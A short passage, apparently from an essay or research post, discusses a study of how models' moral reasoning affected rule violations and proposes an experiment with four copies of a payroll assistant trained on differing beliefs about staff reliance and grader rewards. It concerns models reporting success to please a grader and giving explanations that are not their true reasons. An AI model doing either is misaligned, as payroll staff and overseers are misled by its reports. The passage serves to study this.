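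So the models' reasoning affected their behavior. But violations fell by about the same proportion when the researchers removed the pressure, which suggests that thinking about morality made the models more careful in general. This result doesn't show that the particular reason they gave caused the change.

Højmark and colleagues' design could be adapted to test a moral reason. A developer could train four copies of the payroll assistant on documents that give each copy a different combination of two beliefs: whether the payroll staff act on its reports or always rerun the tests themselves, and whether the grader rewards honest reports or reports of success. If the staff's reliance matters to the assistant, the copies that believe the staff act on their reports should take more care to warn them, whatever the grader rewards. If only the belief about the grader changes the assistant's behavior,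 its explanation about people being paid the wrong amount is false, however well it describes why honesty matters.
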